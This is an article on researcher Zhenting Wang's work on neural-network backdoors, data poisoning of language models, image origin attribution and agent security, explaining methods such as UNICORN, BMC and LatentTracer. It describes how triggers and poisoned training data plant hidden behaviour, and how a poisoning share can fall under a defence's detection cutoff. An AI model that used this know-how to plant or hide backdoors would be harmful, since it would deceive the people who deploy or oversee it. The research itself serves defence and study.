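# Zhenting Wang: research on backdoors, image provenance and the security of language-model agents

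## Education, collaborators and current work

Zhenting Wang is a computer scientist who works on the security and trustworthiness of machine-learning models. He earned his doctorate at Rutgers University. As of May 2026, his homepage listed him as a research scientist senior manager at the Center for Advanced AI at Accenture, a consulting company. Most of his research concerns hidden behaviour that attackers plant in neural networks, ways to trace images and training data to the model that made or used them, and the security and testing of language models that act through software tools. Nearly all his papers have several authors. In this field the first author usually does most of the work and the last supervises it, so his place in the list roughly indicates how much he contributed.

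### Basic concepts

A neural network learns from examples and stores what it has learned in its weights, millions or billions of numbers that nobody can simply read through. A model can therefore contain a *backdoor*, planted behaviour that stays hidden until the input contains a particular *trigger*. An attacker can plant one by slipping altered examples into the training data. Suppose the training pictures for a road-sign classifier include some stop signs with a yellow sticker and the label "speed limit". The classifier reads ordinary signs correctly, so a routine accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor, but a yellow sticker on a stop sign changes its answer. A trigger can also be much less conspicuous, such as a slight change to the colours of the whole picture. In text it can be a word, phrase, sentence structure or style, according to the abstract of a 2025 backdoor-defence paper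 on the ACL Anthology author page *Zhenting Wang*. Some papers call a backdoor a Trojan.

Someone checking a model for backdoors usually has the model but doesn't know what the trigger looks like. One way to look for it is *inversion*. The checker keeps the model fixed, picks an output, and searches by computer for an input, or a change to inputs, that makes the model produce that output. If one small change makes the model give almost every picture the same label, the model may well have a backdoor, and that change is a candidate for the trigger.

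Inversion also works on models that generate images. Given a picture, one can search for an input that would make a particular generator reproduce it, and a very close match is evidence that the generator made the picture. This is one method of *origin attribution*, which means deciding whether a particular model generated a given image, a narrower question than whether the image is AI-made. A more familiar method is watermarking, in which the model's owner adds a signal to generated content to recognise it later. Wang's work on origin attribution mostly tries to do without watermarks.

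An *agent* is a language model that plans and acts through software tools, often with a memory. An ordinary chatbot can suggest how to plan a trip, but an agent can also compare flights and book one. It makes a plan, calls tools, reads the results and plans again. *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) allowed agents up to 20 rounds of this loop per task. Because an agent acts on what it reads, hostile text in a web page or a tool's output can do more damage than it could in a chat.

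### Education and career

Wang took two undergraduate degrees concurrently from September 2017 to July 2021, a B.S. in computer science, with highest honours, from the University of Leeds in England and a B.E. in computer science and technology from Southwest Jiaotong University in China. His October 2023 CV lists both (Wang, 2023). His first research had little to do with security. He was second author of a 2020 paper on detecting vehicles in congested scenes and first author of a 2022 paper on vehicle detection.

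By then he was at Rutgers, where he had started his doctorate in September 2021. He had two advisers, Shiqing Ma and Dimitris Metaxas, but his early papers were mostly with Ma, who co-wrote ten of the 12 papers and preprints on the 2023 CV, all except the two on vehicles. Metaxas co-wrote one, a preprint on detecting the unauthorised use of images to train a generator. Ma left Rutgers partway through Wang's doctorate. UMass Amherst's *Shiqing Ma* profile dates his assistant professorship at Rutgers to 2019–2023 and lists him now as an associate professor at Amherst. Wang finished his doctorate at Rutgers, and Metaxas co-wrote many more of his papers in 2024 and 2025, often with Ma.

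Wang's doctoral research widened over time, and backdoors became one topic among several. Rutgers University's *CS Events* (2023) lists his qualifying exam on 29 May 2023 under the title "Defending against Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks". Rutgers University (2025) scheduled his doctoral defence for 6 May 2025 under the title "Understanding and Enhancing Trustworthiness in Multimodal AI". Multimodal models handle more than one kind of data, typically pictures together with text.

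An internship probably explains part of this. In May 2023, the month of the exam, Wang joined Sony AI, the electronics company's research arm, as a research scientist intern under Lingjuan Lyu. He was still there at the end of October, and papers on generated images soon followed. He also interned as a research scientist in Meta's GenAI group, which must have been later because his October 2023 CV does not include it. *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling*, a paper from the same period, has Wang as the first of 15 authors, who include Lyu, Ma and Metaxas. It is about using a multimodal language model to judge whether images are safe. The computer-vision conference CVPR made it a "highlight" in 2025, which Wang says places it in the top 2.9 per cent.

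At Accenture he has worked mainly on agents. He is first author of the paper on *MCP-Bench*, a test of agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. All 11 authors are affiliated with Accenture, and two are also affiliated with the University of California, Berkeley. Quan Liu and Yujia Bao, two of his co-authors on the paper, also worked with him on *PromptBridge*, a 2025 preprint about transferring prompts from one language model to another.

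### Collaborators and venues

Wang began the backdoor work with Ma and Juan Zhai, who works largely in software engineering. Zhai co-wrote four of the backdoor papers on the 2023 CV, all with Wang as first author, including UNICORN, a method for inverting many kinds of triggers. Zhai is now an assistant professor at Amherst as well. Wang, Zhai and Ma continued to collaborate after the move and published a defence for language models in 2025.

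Wang also collaborated on backdoor research with Xiangyu Zhang's group at Purdue University in Indiana. Ma had earned his doctorate there in 2019, which may be how the two groups came together. Wang and Zhang's students worked on scanning, which means examining a finished model for signs of a backdoor. Scanning is difficult partly because a model can react to an ordinary feature of its inputs much as it would to a planted trigger. Their joint papers include one on telling the two apart and another on backdoor-like weaknesses in models that nobody has tampered with. According to Wang's CV, the groups' joint team, "PurdueRutgers", came fourth on the detection track of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

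Most of Wang's work on images has been with Lyu's team at Sony AI, with Chen Chen, Vikash Sehwag and Minzhou Pan as recurring co-authors. The topics include origin attribution, unauthorised training data, invisible watermarks, and image generators that reproduce protected characters or other intellectual property. The Sony colleagues and the two Rutgers advisers are co-authors of LatentTracer, a method for tracing images to a common class of generators. Siyuan Cheng, who co-authored the Purdue study of untampered models, is first author of a 2025 paper on detecting synthetic images, whose co-authors include Lyu, Wang, Zhang and Sehwag.

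Wang's main academic collaborator on language models and agents has been Yongfeng Zhang, whom Rutgers University listed as an associate professor in September 2025. Wang is usually in the middle of the author list on their joint papers. He is fifth of eight on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks and defences for agents, and fifth of 13 on a study of the layers at which language models come to represent simple and complex concepts. Kai Mei, the third author of Agent Security Bench, was also the second author of UNICORN, one of Wang's backdoor papers. Other papers with Yongfeng Zhang are further from security. One presents a way to rewrite the data in a prompt so that the model does better on it, and another describes how to disguise private information in a prompt, partly with emojis, before it goes to a cloud service.

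Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences. These are the main ones where Wang's papers have appeared, with one example for each.

| Conference | Example | Wang's place |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), 2022 | *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* | fourth of six |
| International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), 2023 | *UNICORN* | first of four |
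| Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), 2023 | *Where Did I Come From? Origin Attribution of AI-Generated Images* | first of five |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2024 | *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* | joint first of six |
| International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), 2024 | *How to Trace Latent Generative Model Generated Images without Artificial Watermark?* | first of six |
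| Nations of the Americas Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (NAACL), Findings, 2025 | *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* | first of six |

Database searches for Wang can return work by other researchers with the same name. The *Zhenting Wang* entry in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, is marked as only a disambiguation page. It lists his papers alongside work on robots that assemble objects from instruction manuals and a study of desertification in northern China. It also lists a 2019 paper on protecting computer memory against overflow attacks, which seems closer to his field but is not on his CV.

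### Stated purpose and interests

The talks listed on Wang's 2023 CV cover topics in the same order as his doctoral research. The first three, given between November 2022 and May 2023, were about backdoors. Two were at Rutgers, and the third presented UNICORN at ICLR. In September 2023 he spoke at Sony AI about origin attribution and detecting unauthorised data use, and in October he spoke about origin attribution again at Peraton Labs, a research company. He later co-organised a workshop on data for generative models at ICML 2025.

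The abstracts of Wang's co-authored papers show most clearly what the work is for. The NAACL paper in the table calls backdoors "a severe threat to the trustworthiness" of language models. A 2026 paper on bias, with Wang as last author, is motivated by the growing use of language models in decisions where unfair treatment of demographic groups is unacceptable. Another 2026 paper, on which he is seventh of 13 authors, aims for models that follow safety principles without refusing harmless requests. Wang has also co-authored papers on attacks, some that plant backdoors and some that bypass language models' safety training. The two attack-paper abstracts on the Anthology's *Zhenting Wang* page describe weaknesses in current models and in earlier attacks and report how often the new attacks succeed, but don't state a defensive purpose.

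Wang's stated research interests have changed almost completely since October 2023, when he named trustworthy machine learning, "especially responsible GAI (generative artificial intelligence) and backdoor attacks&defenses". His 2026 homepage lists agents, agent training, reasoning and post-training, but not security or trustworthiness. Post-training is the stage at which developers shape a language model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text.

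The papers partly support this. *DUMP*, a preprint with Wang as first author, is about automatically choosing which kinds of problems a language model should practise on during reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards. *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (2025), on which he shares first authorship with Tingxu Han, is about cost. Language models often solve problems by writing out intermediate steps, which the researchers found were needlessly long. Stating a limit in the prompt shortens them, but how well this works depends heavily on the limit, so the method sets one for each problem according to its difficulty. This reduced costs with only a slight drop in accuracy.

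Neither paper is directly about safety. But the two 2026 papers on bias and safety principles are as recent as any on agents, so the new list probably reflects his job at Accenture more than the full range of his work. The change is clearest for backdoors, which were the subject of eight of the 12 entries on the 2023 CV but are the main subject of only one of the 14 selected publications on the homepage, UNICORN.

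## Finding hidden backdoors in neural networks

Most of Wang's work on detecting backdoors assumes that someone has a trained image classifier and a few correctly labelled pictures, and wants to know whether the classifier contains a backdoor. They don't have the training data or know what the trigger looks like, but they can read the model's weights and compute its gradients, which show how a small change to an input would change the output. This white-box access is enough for inversion, a search for the trigger, provided the search starts from some idea of what a trigger is.

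### The patch assumption

In Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method by Bolun Wang (a different researcher) and colleagues, a trigger is a small, fixed patch of pixels:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · t

Here x is the original picture and x′ is the picture with the trigger. The pattern t holds the trigger's colours, and the mask m determines where they go. Where m is 0 the original pixel stays, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. For each label, the method adjusts m and t until the network gives nearly every picture that label, while keeping the mask small. Without the size limit, the search could paste a cat over every picture to get the label "cat".

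This works poorly when the trigger changes the picture in a way that no small fixed patch can reproduce. A photo filter changes every pixel. Warping shifts parts of the picture slightly, so the same warp changes different pixels in different pictures. Colour quantisation, the trigger in Wang's attack paper *BppAttack*, reduces the number of colour levels, and its effect on a pixel depends on the pixel's original colour.

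*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, a NeurIPS 2022 paper by Wang (first author), Mei and three colleagues, reports a test of K-arm, a relative of Neural Cleanse that needs less compute. K-arm caught all 20 models with patch triggers but none of the 20 with filter triggers.

### A constraint inside the model

The same paper introduced FeatureRE, which looks for regularities in the model's internal features instead of in the picture's pixels. Features are the numbers that a classifier computes from a picture before it chooses a label. The researchers found that in backdoored models, the trigger pushed certain features to nearly the same values whatever else the picture showed. Pictures with the trigger lay close to a flat surface, or hyperplane, in the space of features, while ordinary pictures did not. This makes sense because a trigger that works on every picture has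 to override the rest of the content.

FeatureRE trains a small network to alter pictures while searching for a mask that selects up to 5 per cent of the model's features. The altered pictures must resemble the originals, and the selected features must vary little from one altered picture to the next. Setting those features to their average values must also make the model give the target label. If it gives that label more than 80 per cent of the time, FeatureRE reports a backdoor.

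FeatureRE's average detection accuracy was 93 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, it scored 98 per cent for patches, 93 per cent for both filters and warping, and 95 per cent for "input-aware" triggers, which differ from picture to picture. The researchers also tested it against an attacker who knew about it and trained the model to evade it. Detection accuracy fell to 65 per cent, but the model was also less accurate on ordinary pictures, at 87.36 per cent compared with 94.34 per cent with a standard patch backdoor.

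### How UNICORN works

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, went back to the patch formula but dropped the assumption that the patch consists of pixels. A trigger that looks complicated in pixels may be simple in some other representation of the picture. A filter changes every pixel, for example, but it might change only a few values in a representation that stores overall colour separately from shape. Their general definition of a trigger is:

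x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · t)

The function φ converts the picture into the other representation, the mask and pattern apply a patch there, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back into pixels. If φ leaves the picture unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula.

The checker doesn't know φ either, so UNICORN has to search for it as well. It uses two neural networks of the same design, one for φ and the other for its inverse, and adjusts them together with m and t until pictures with the trigger get the chosen label. It then does the same for the other labels. Two networks with this much freedom could redraw the picture completely, so the search has four constraints:

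- Converting a picture and converting it back, with no trigger added, must return almost the same picture.
- The mask may cover only about 10 per cent of the new representation.
- The picture with the trigger must look like the original. The researchers required a score above 0.85 on SSIM, a standard measure of visual similarity on which identical pictures score 1.
- Trigger features must work separately from ordinary ones. UNICORN takes a small group of features from a picture with the trigger and all the other features from a different, clean picture. The model must still give the target label.

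The last constraint uses the same regularity as FeatureRE. To check that regularity, the researchers took a model with a patch backdoor, kept the trigger features and swapped in ordinary features from 100 random clean pictures. The model still gave the target label 95.32 per cent of the time.

With only ten clean pictures per class, UNICORN produced inverted triggers that succeeded on an average of 95.60 per cent of new pictures across eight attacks and two datasets. Its largest gain over Neural Cleanse was for colour quantisation, with 99.33 per cent success against 55.83 per cent on the same type of network. In another network, removing the separation constraint cut average success from 94.25 to 64.56 per cent. The search for a suitable representation matters too, since adding the constraint to Neural Cleanse raised success on one filter trigger only from 63.63 to 70.35 per cent. UNICORN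 took 2.7 times as long to run as Neural Cleanse.

### What an inverted trigger proves

The search looks for a pattern that fools the model, so a high success rate shows only that it found one, not that an attacker planted it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that UNICORN's triggers may differ from the planted ones, because a backdoored model also reacts to patterns that resemble its trigger.

Telling backdoored models from clean ones is a better test of the method. The UNICORN paper reports this test in an appendix for three attacks, each with 20 backdoored and 20 clean models. A model was flagged if the inverted trigger for any label worked more than 90 per cent of the time. UNICORN classified 95.0 per cent of models correctly for the patch attack, 97.5 per cent for the filter attack and 92.5 per cent for the warping attack, compared with 95.0, 52.5 and 67.5 per cent for Neural Cleanse.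 UNICORN wrongly flagged one of the 20 clean models in each group. The appendix has no such test for quantisation, the attack on which UNICORN's lead in inversion was greatest.

Clean models outside this test may be harder to recognise as clean. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), Tao, Wang and colleagues searched 56 ordinary models downloaded from the internet. Wang was second of ten authors, and a version of the study appeared at the security conference ACSAC in 2024 as *Exploring Inherent Backdoors*. Every model had at least one pattern that worked like a backdoor although nobody had planted it. The researchers found 315 of these patterns, while existing scanners found at most 65. In one image classifier, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels caused 93.82 per cent of test pictures to get the same label. In a model that classifies film reviews, adding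 the word "tomatoes" changed 90 per cent of the classifications.

Tao and colleagues attribute these inherent backdoors mainly to the make-up of the training data. Their count isn't directly comparable with UNICORN's few false alarms, partly because they also included patterns that only turn one class into another, a weaker requirement than fooling the model on inputs from every class. An inverted trigger can be a real weakness without being evidence of tampering. An attacker could exploit an inherent backdoor just as well as a planted one, so a user deciding whether to deploy a model may not care whether the backdoor was planted, though someone investigating the supplier would. Wang was also first of four authors on *Training with More Confidence*, a NeurIPS 2022 paper on preventing both planted and inherent backdoors during training.

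Inversion can also identify the wrong target label. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, ran several inversion methods on models whose target label they knew. For each attack, they trained ten models and ran each method five times per model. They checked whether the model's most common prediction for the inverted triggers was the attacker's target. The table compares their results with those in the UNICORN paper. Both papers used CIFAR-10 and the ResNet-18 architecture.

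| Trigger | Inverted trigger works, Wang and colleagues: Neural Cleanse | UNICORN | Correct target found, Xu and colleagues: Neural Cleanse | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.40% | 99.61% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended pattern | 90.75% | 99.74% | 100% | 96% |
| Warping | 61.90% | 99.95% | 16% | 86% |
| Colour quantisation | 55.83% | 99.33% | 16% | 34% |
| Input-aware | not tested | not tested | 18% | 18% |

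The two papers roughly agree on warping, since UNICORN's own appendix reports that it caught 18 of 20 backdoored models. Their results for quantisation differ widely, perhaps partly because they measured different things. A search can find one pattern that works for the planted label and another that works for a different label, then pick the wrong one. Differences in how the two groups trained their models and set up the search could also matter.

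FeatureRE did worse than UNICORN on every attack except input-aware triggers. On those, it found the right target in 22 per cent of trials, although its own paper reports catching 19 of 20 such models. Xu and colleagues were presenting a rival method, so their exact figures for competitors call for some caution. Their method found the target in at least 98 per cent of trials for every attack.

Xu and colleagues' results on removing backdoors are easier to reconcile with the original paper. FeatureRE can disable a backdoor by reversing the sign of the features it has identified. In the 2022 tests, which covered filters, warping and input-aware triggers, this cut average attack success from 96.76 to 0.26 per cent. Xu and colleagues also found that it worked on CIFAR-10 for warping and input-aware triggers, leaving success rates below 0.5 per cent. But they found that patches still succeeded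 35.42 per cent of the time and quantisation 100 per cent, so the 2022 average is a poor guide to how well FeatureRE removes types of trigger that the original tests left out.

### Repetition and backdoors in text

*Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) approaches the problem from the training data. It considers a defender who wants to train a clean model on a collection of texts that may be poisoned. Zhenting Wang is the first of six authors on this NAACL 2025 paper.

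Language models can memorise whole passages that recur in their training data. The researchers describe a backdoor as memorisation of something smaller, the trigger that many poisoned texts share. They conclude that such repeated elements "are necessary for successful backdoor attacks". DIAGNOSIS, covered in the next section, uses a similar effect for protection.

Part of their case is mathematical. Suppose N training texts contain the trigger and all have the attacker's label. Under simplifying assumptions, including only two labels and a finite set of d possible models, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

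error on new texts with the trigger < error on training texts with the trigger + √((log d + log(1/δ)) / 2N)

"Error" here means failing to give the attacker's label. As N grows, the last term shrinks, which lowers the upper limit on the error and so guarantees a more reliable backdoor. When N is small, the limit is loose and the backdoor could still work well. The formula therefore explains why repetition helps but doesn't prove that it is necessary.

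The evidence for necessity is experimental. On SST-2, a set of 6,920 film-review sentences, attacks with 1 to 25 poisoned examples succeeded less than half the time.

The defence, called Bad Memorization Cleanser (BMC), follows from this idea:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. List every word, sentence, structure or style that occurs in more than 0.5 per cent of the texts. For words in SST-2, this reduced 15,104 possibilities to 368.
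3. Add each candidate to texts that lack it. If at least 85 per cent of them then get the same label, treat the candidate as a trigger.
4. Delete the texts that contain a trigger and train again.

Across three datasets and four kinds of attack, BMC cut average attack success from 93.41 to 11.20 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary texts fell only from 92.74 to 91.89 per cent. Both results were close to those of models trained on the same data with exactly the poisoned texts removed. BMC found every planted trigger. In a dataset of offensive posts, it also flagged three insults that nobody had planted, because they were frequent and strongly associated with the label "offensive". These insults are inherent backdoors that are visible in the data.

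Nearly all these tests used models that sort text into categories. The researchers also ran one small test on Alpaca 7B, a model that writes answers. An attack that made it write negatively about Joe Biden succeeded 44.5 per cent of the time before the defence and 0 per cent afterwards.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues later found that adding clean examples can make a backdoor stronger, which seems to contradict this account (*Homeopathic Learning*, 2026). In one experiment they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model told to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, but every request for a list included the name Michael. The resulting model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists requested without the name, the model answered in German to 72.0 per cent of test questions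 that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

Clarke and colleagues explain this by contrast. If every training example has both the name and the number task, the model can't tell which of them goes with the hidden trait. Clean examples of the same task point to the name. They offer a simple formula for the share L of the trait that the model shows when it sees the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + q · k))

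In the formula, n is the number of poisoned examples, k is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constant a represents the model's resistance to linking the trait with the task, and c, which is much larger, represents its resistance to linking the trait with the trigger. Adding similar clean examples raises L, but only up to 1 / (1 + c/n), a limit that depends on the number of poisoned examples. The researchers treat the formula as a simplified hypothesis. It doesn't explain, for instance, why a very large number of poisoned examples sometimes worked without any clean ones.

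Both papers are consistent with repetition being necessary. In the German experiment, removing the names eliminated the effect, and Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples even with 100,000 clean ones. But the papers conflict over frequency. Wang and colleagues conclude that a backdoor gets stronger as the trigger appears in a larger share of the data, whereas in the German experiment the backdoor went from absent to strong when the clean lists reduced that share from 100 per cent to under 5 per cent.

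The earlier experiments couldn't have revealed this because they varied the number of poisoned texts in a dataset of fixed size. Their number and share therefore rose together, and there were always plenty of clean texts for contrast. The formula in the 2024 paper also depends on the number N, not the share.

The difference matters for BMC because its cut-off is a share of the training data. Five hundred examples among 100,500 are just under 0.5 per cent, so BMC at its default setting wouldn't consider the trigger. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, regardless of the amount of clean data. A lower cut-off would help, but BMC would have to test more candidates. It probably still wouldn't be enough for the German backdoor, because BMC tests candidates on the training texts themselves, and adding "Michael" to a request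 for numbers would probably just produce more numbers.

### Trigger inversion since 2023

The results for FeatureRE and UNICORN are now mainly of historical interest. They concern image classifiers that are small by current standards, and the method doesn't transfer easily to large language models. A search can adjust a pixel's colour gradually, but with text it has to swap whole words, and the number of possible phrases is vast. The attacker's target is also unknown and could be any text rather than one of ten labels. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) lists these among the reasons older inversion methods fail on language models. A search can also mistake ordinary words for triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that "magnificent" naturally pushes a review towards "positive", so the search has to exclude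 such words.

BAIT, a 2025 method from other researchers, searches for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. Given an ordinary prompt followed by the first word of the target text, a backdoored model tends to complete the rest even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as a possible beginning. The continuation normally depends on the prompt, so BAIT flags the model if the same continuation keeps appearing after unrelated prompts.

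BAIT achieved an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 153 language models, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods, according to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026). ROC-AUC is the chance that a scanner scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, and guessing would give 0.5.

BAIT can also work without seeing a model's internals. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a test on three older OpenAI models, including a version of GPT-3.5, that the researchers could access only through the company's fine-tuning service. TrojAI was a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, and also funded FeatureRE and UNICORN.

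Other researchers have continued to use inversion for images too. InverTune (2026) applies it to models that match pictures with text. The method first estimates the attacker's target, then reconstructs a trigger and uses that trigger to remove the backdoor.

BAIT depends on the target being a fixed piece of text. With the German backdoor, the model's answers are all in the same language but their text differs from question to question, so BAIT would probably miss it.

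## Tracing images and training data to a model

During his internship at Sony AI, Wang used inversion to trace pictures to the generators that made them. He also worked on detecting models that someone has trained on pictures without permission. Four questions in this area are easy to confuse:

- Is the picture synthetic? CO-SPY, the 2025 paper by Siyuan Cheng, Wang and others, combines features of a picture's content and its pixels to decide this.
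- Which model made it? This is origin attribution, the subject of Wang's RONAN and LatentTracer. If the answer for one model is no, the picture could still be a photograph or the work of another model.
- Does it carry a watermark? Minzhou Pan, Wang (second of six authors) and colleagues presented a method at the computer-vision conference ECCV in 2024 for detecting invisible watermarks without access to the system that added them. A watermark shows only that someone marked the picture, and people mark photographs too.
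- Did someone use it to train a model? Wang's method for this is DIAGNOSIS, which examines a model's output for signs of what went into its training.

### RONAN and the case against watermarks

A watermark can't help trace an image to a model if the model's owner never added one, and adding one can make pictures slightly worse. In *Alteration-free and Model-agnostic Origin Attribution of Generated Images*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) also point out that two models can use the same watermark, and that someone can steal a watermark and put it on other pictures. They wanted evidence that would hold up better in a dispute, for example when a company suspects that someone has stolen its model and is selling the output. NeurIPS published the paper as *Where Did I Come From?* the same year.

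Their method, RONAN, searches for an input i that makes the model M reproduce the picture x as closely as possible. The difference that remains is the reconstruction loss:

loss(M, x) = the smallest difference between M(i) and x over all inputs i

RONAN tests whether a model made a picture by searching for an input that makes the model reproduce it. A perfect search would leave no error if the model made the picture, and some error otherwise. Real searches are imperfect, and a plain picture is easier to rebuild than a detailed one whatever its origin. RONAN therefore divides the model's error by the error that an unrelated reference model leaves on the same picture.

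RONAN's accuracy was 94.2 per cent when the other pictures were the model's own training data, and 95.3 per cent when they came from models with a different architecture. Most of these generators were small even by 2023 standards. The only test on Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, used 20 generated pictures of Shiba dogs and 20 photographs. Accuracy in that test was 87.5 per cent, and 75 per cent without the correction for detail.

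### How LatentTracer works

Stable Diffusion works in two stages. It first produces a latent, a compressed code for the picture, and then a decoder turns the latent into pixels. The first stage depends on the prompt, random noise and settings that the user chose and the checker doesn't know. Wang, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *How to Trace Latent Generative Model Generated Images without Artificial Watermark?*, avoid this problem by inverting only the decoder, which always turns the same latent into the same picture. Their method, LatentTracer, has four steps:

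1. Run the picture through the model's encoder to get a first guess at the latent.
2. Decode the guess and measure how far the result is from the picture.
3. Use the decoder's gradients to adjust the latent so that this loss falls, and repeat for 100 steps.
4. Attribute the picture to the model if the final loss is below a threshold.

The checker generates 100 pictures with the model and sets the threshold at the mean of their losses plus about 3.2 standard deviations, using the multiple from the paper's formula. If the losses followed a bell curve, fewer than one in 1,000 of the model's own pictures would exceed the threshold. In the tests about 4 per cent did, which suggests that some pictures are much harder to rebuild than the rest.

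For Stable Diffusion v1-5, the encoder's estimate was on average 0.019 from the true latent, compared with 1.930 for a random starting point. Starting from the estimate cut the time per picture from 88.1 to 21.8 seconds. But the estimate isn't enough by itself, because without the third step the losses for the model's own pictures and for other pictures overlapped heavily.

For the main test, the researchers generated 500 pictures with each of six models. LatentTracer distinguished the inspected model's pictures from those of another model with an average accuracy of 93.4 per cent, and from real photographs with an average accuracy of 97.9 per cent. RONAN scored about 50 per cent in the test against other models, no better than guessing, because it attributed nearly every picture to the model it was inspecting.

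### What a match is worth

These tests used equal numbers of the model's own pictures and others, which is rare in practice. LatentTracer did worst at telling Stable Diffusion v1-5's pictures from Stable Diffusion XL's. It recognised 477 of v1-5's 500 pictures but also attributed 85 of XL's 500 to v1-5.

Suppose an investigator examines 10,000 pictures, 100 of them from v1-5 and the rest from XL. At those rates, LatentTracer would flag about 95 of the 100 and 1,683 of the other 9,900. Only about 5 per cent of the flagged pictures would really come from v1-5. If the other 9,900 were photographs, the figure would be about 35 per cent. (The paper doesn't make this calculation, but both figures follow from its counts.)

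A match is more likely to be correct when there is already reason to suspect that the model made the picture. If the odds were even beforehand, a match in the v1-5 and XL test would be right about 85 per cent of the time. A stricter threshold would also reduce false matches, but it would miss more of the model's own pictures.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs white-box access to the model, so an outsider can't use it on a closed service such as Midjourney, although the service's owner could. In *Which Model Generated This Image?*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) propose a way around this that needs only a few sample images from the model.

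Second, each model must have its own autoencoder. Stable Diffusion v1-4 and v1-5 share one, so the researchers left that pair out of the test. People who fine-tune an open generator often keep its autoencoder, so a match with v1-5 could also mean that the image came from one of its many derivatives.

### Newer generators and edited pictures

The original paper inspected only four models and used the other two only as sources of comparison pictures. In *AEDR*, Chao Wang (not Zhenting Wang), Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the original paper's published code on eight models. The table gives average accuracy against both photographs and other models' pictures for the original method and for their own, AEDR.

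| Inspected model | Inspected in the original paper? | LatentTracer | AEDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | yes | 91.39% | 98.45% |
| Stable Diffusion 2-base | yes | 96.43% | 99.10% |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | yes | 93.13% | 82.93% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | no | 61.70% | 99.66% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | no | 63.98% | 99.50% |
| VQ-Diffusion | no | 54.44% | 90.85% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | no | 48.96% | 96.70% |
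| FLUX.1 | no | 52.10% | 96.65% |

In tests by Chao Wang's group, LatentTracer did well on every model that the original paper had inspected and badly on all the others. The group was promoting a rival method, but its figures for the first three models are close to those in the original paper, which makes the failures it reported on the rest more credible.

The researchers blame the quality of newer models. With FLUX.1, LatentTracer can rebuild almost any picture with a very small loss, so a small loss is no longer good evidence that the model generated the picture. LatentTracer attributed 499 of 500 photographs to Stable Diffusion 3.5. It also lacks RONAN's correction for how detailed a picture is.

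AEDR runs a picture through a model's autoencoder twice and divides the first reconstruction loss by the second. A picture the model generated changes by about the same small amount on each pass, so a ratio near 1 suggests that the model made it. Other pictures change more on the first pass, which brings them closer to what the decoder normally produces. AEDR needs no gradients and takes about 1 per cent of the time of earlier reconstruction-based methods.

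Editing a picture also lowers LatentTracer's accuracy. The original paper tested this on one pair of older models, where accuracy was 98.0 per cent on unedited pictures, 95.2 per cent after JPEG compression at quality 90, 89.3 per cent at quality 50 and 78.4 per cent after the strongest blur. The paper mentions cropping but gives no figure for it.

Chao Wang's group later tested tracing methods on images from seven generators, including FLUX.2, under 12 kinds of editing (Wang, Yang and colleagues, *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, 2026). LatentTracer's ROC-AUC averaged about 0.77 on unedited images (guessing gives 0.5). The average fell to 0.69 after JPEG compression at quality 90 and to 0.55 after cropping removed an eighth of the height and width. These averages include generators on which the method already did badly, so they don't contradict the original figures. The sampling method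 of Liu and colleagues, which needs no access to the model, scored between 0.53 and 0.81 on unedited images, depending on the generator.

The group's new method, SpCon, also uses two passes through the autoencoder, but it compares the changes separately for coarse and fine detail in each colour. It averaged 0.97 across all conditions when the checker had sample pictures from the competing generators, and 0.88 without them. Three edits in a row still reduced the score with samples to 0.64. SpCon also can't reliably separate models that share an autoencoder.

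### Are generated images "naturally watermarked"?

The LatentTracer paper suggests that today's generated images may be "naturally watermarked by the decoder". Its results show that some decoders leave an unintended trace that can be detected. AEDR's results suggest that newer decoders also leave a trace, though LatentTracer can't detect it.

But the trace comes from the decoder, and a picture can pass through a decoder without the model having generated it. The paper's test of different types of autoencoder shows this. The researchers ran real images through each autoencoder and counted the results as the model's own pictures, and LatentTracer separated them from the originals with more than 97 per cent accuracy.

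This was a reasonable way to test the decoder, but it also means that someone could make a photograph look like Stable Diffusion's work by running it through the model's public autoencoder. Forgery was one of the reasons for avoiding watermarks, and a natural watermark doesn't remove that risk. An owner also can't strengthen a natural watermark or give each customer's copy a different one, as they could with a deliberate watermark.

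### Marking a dataset

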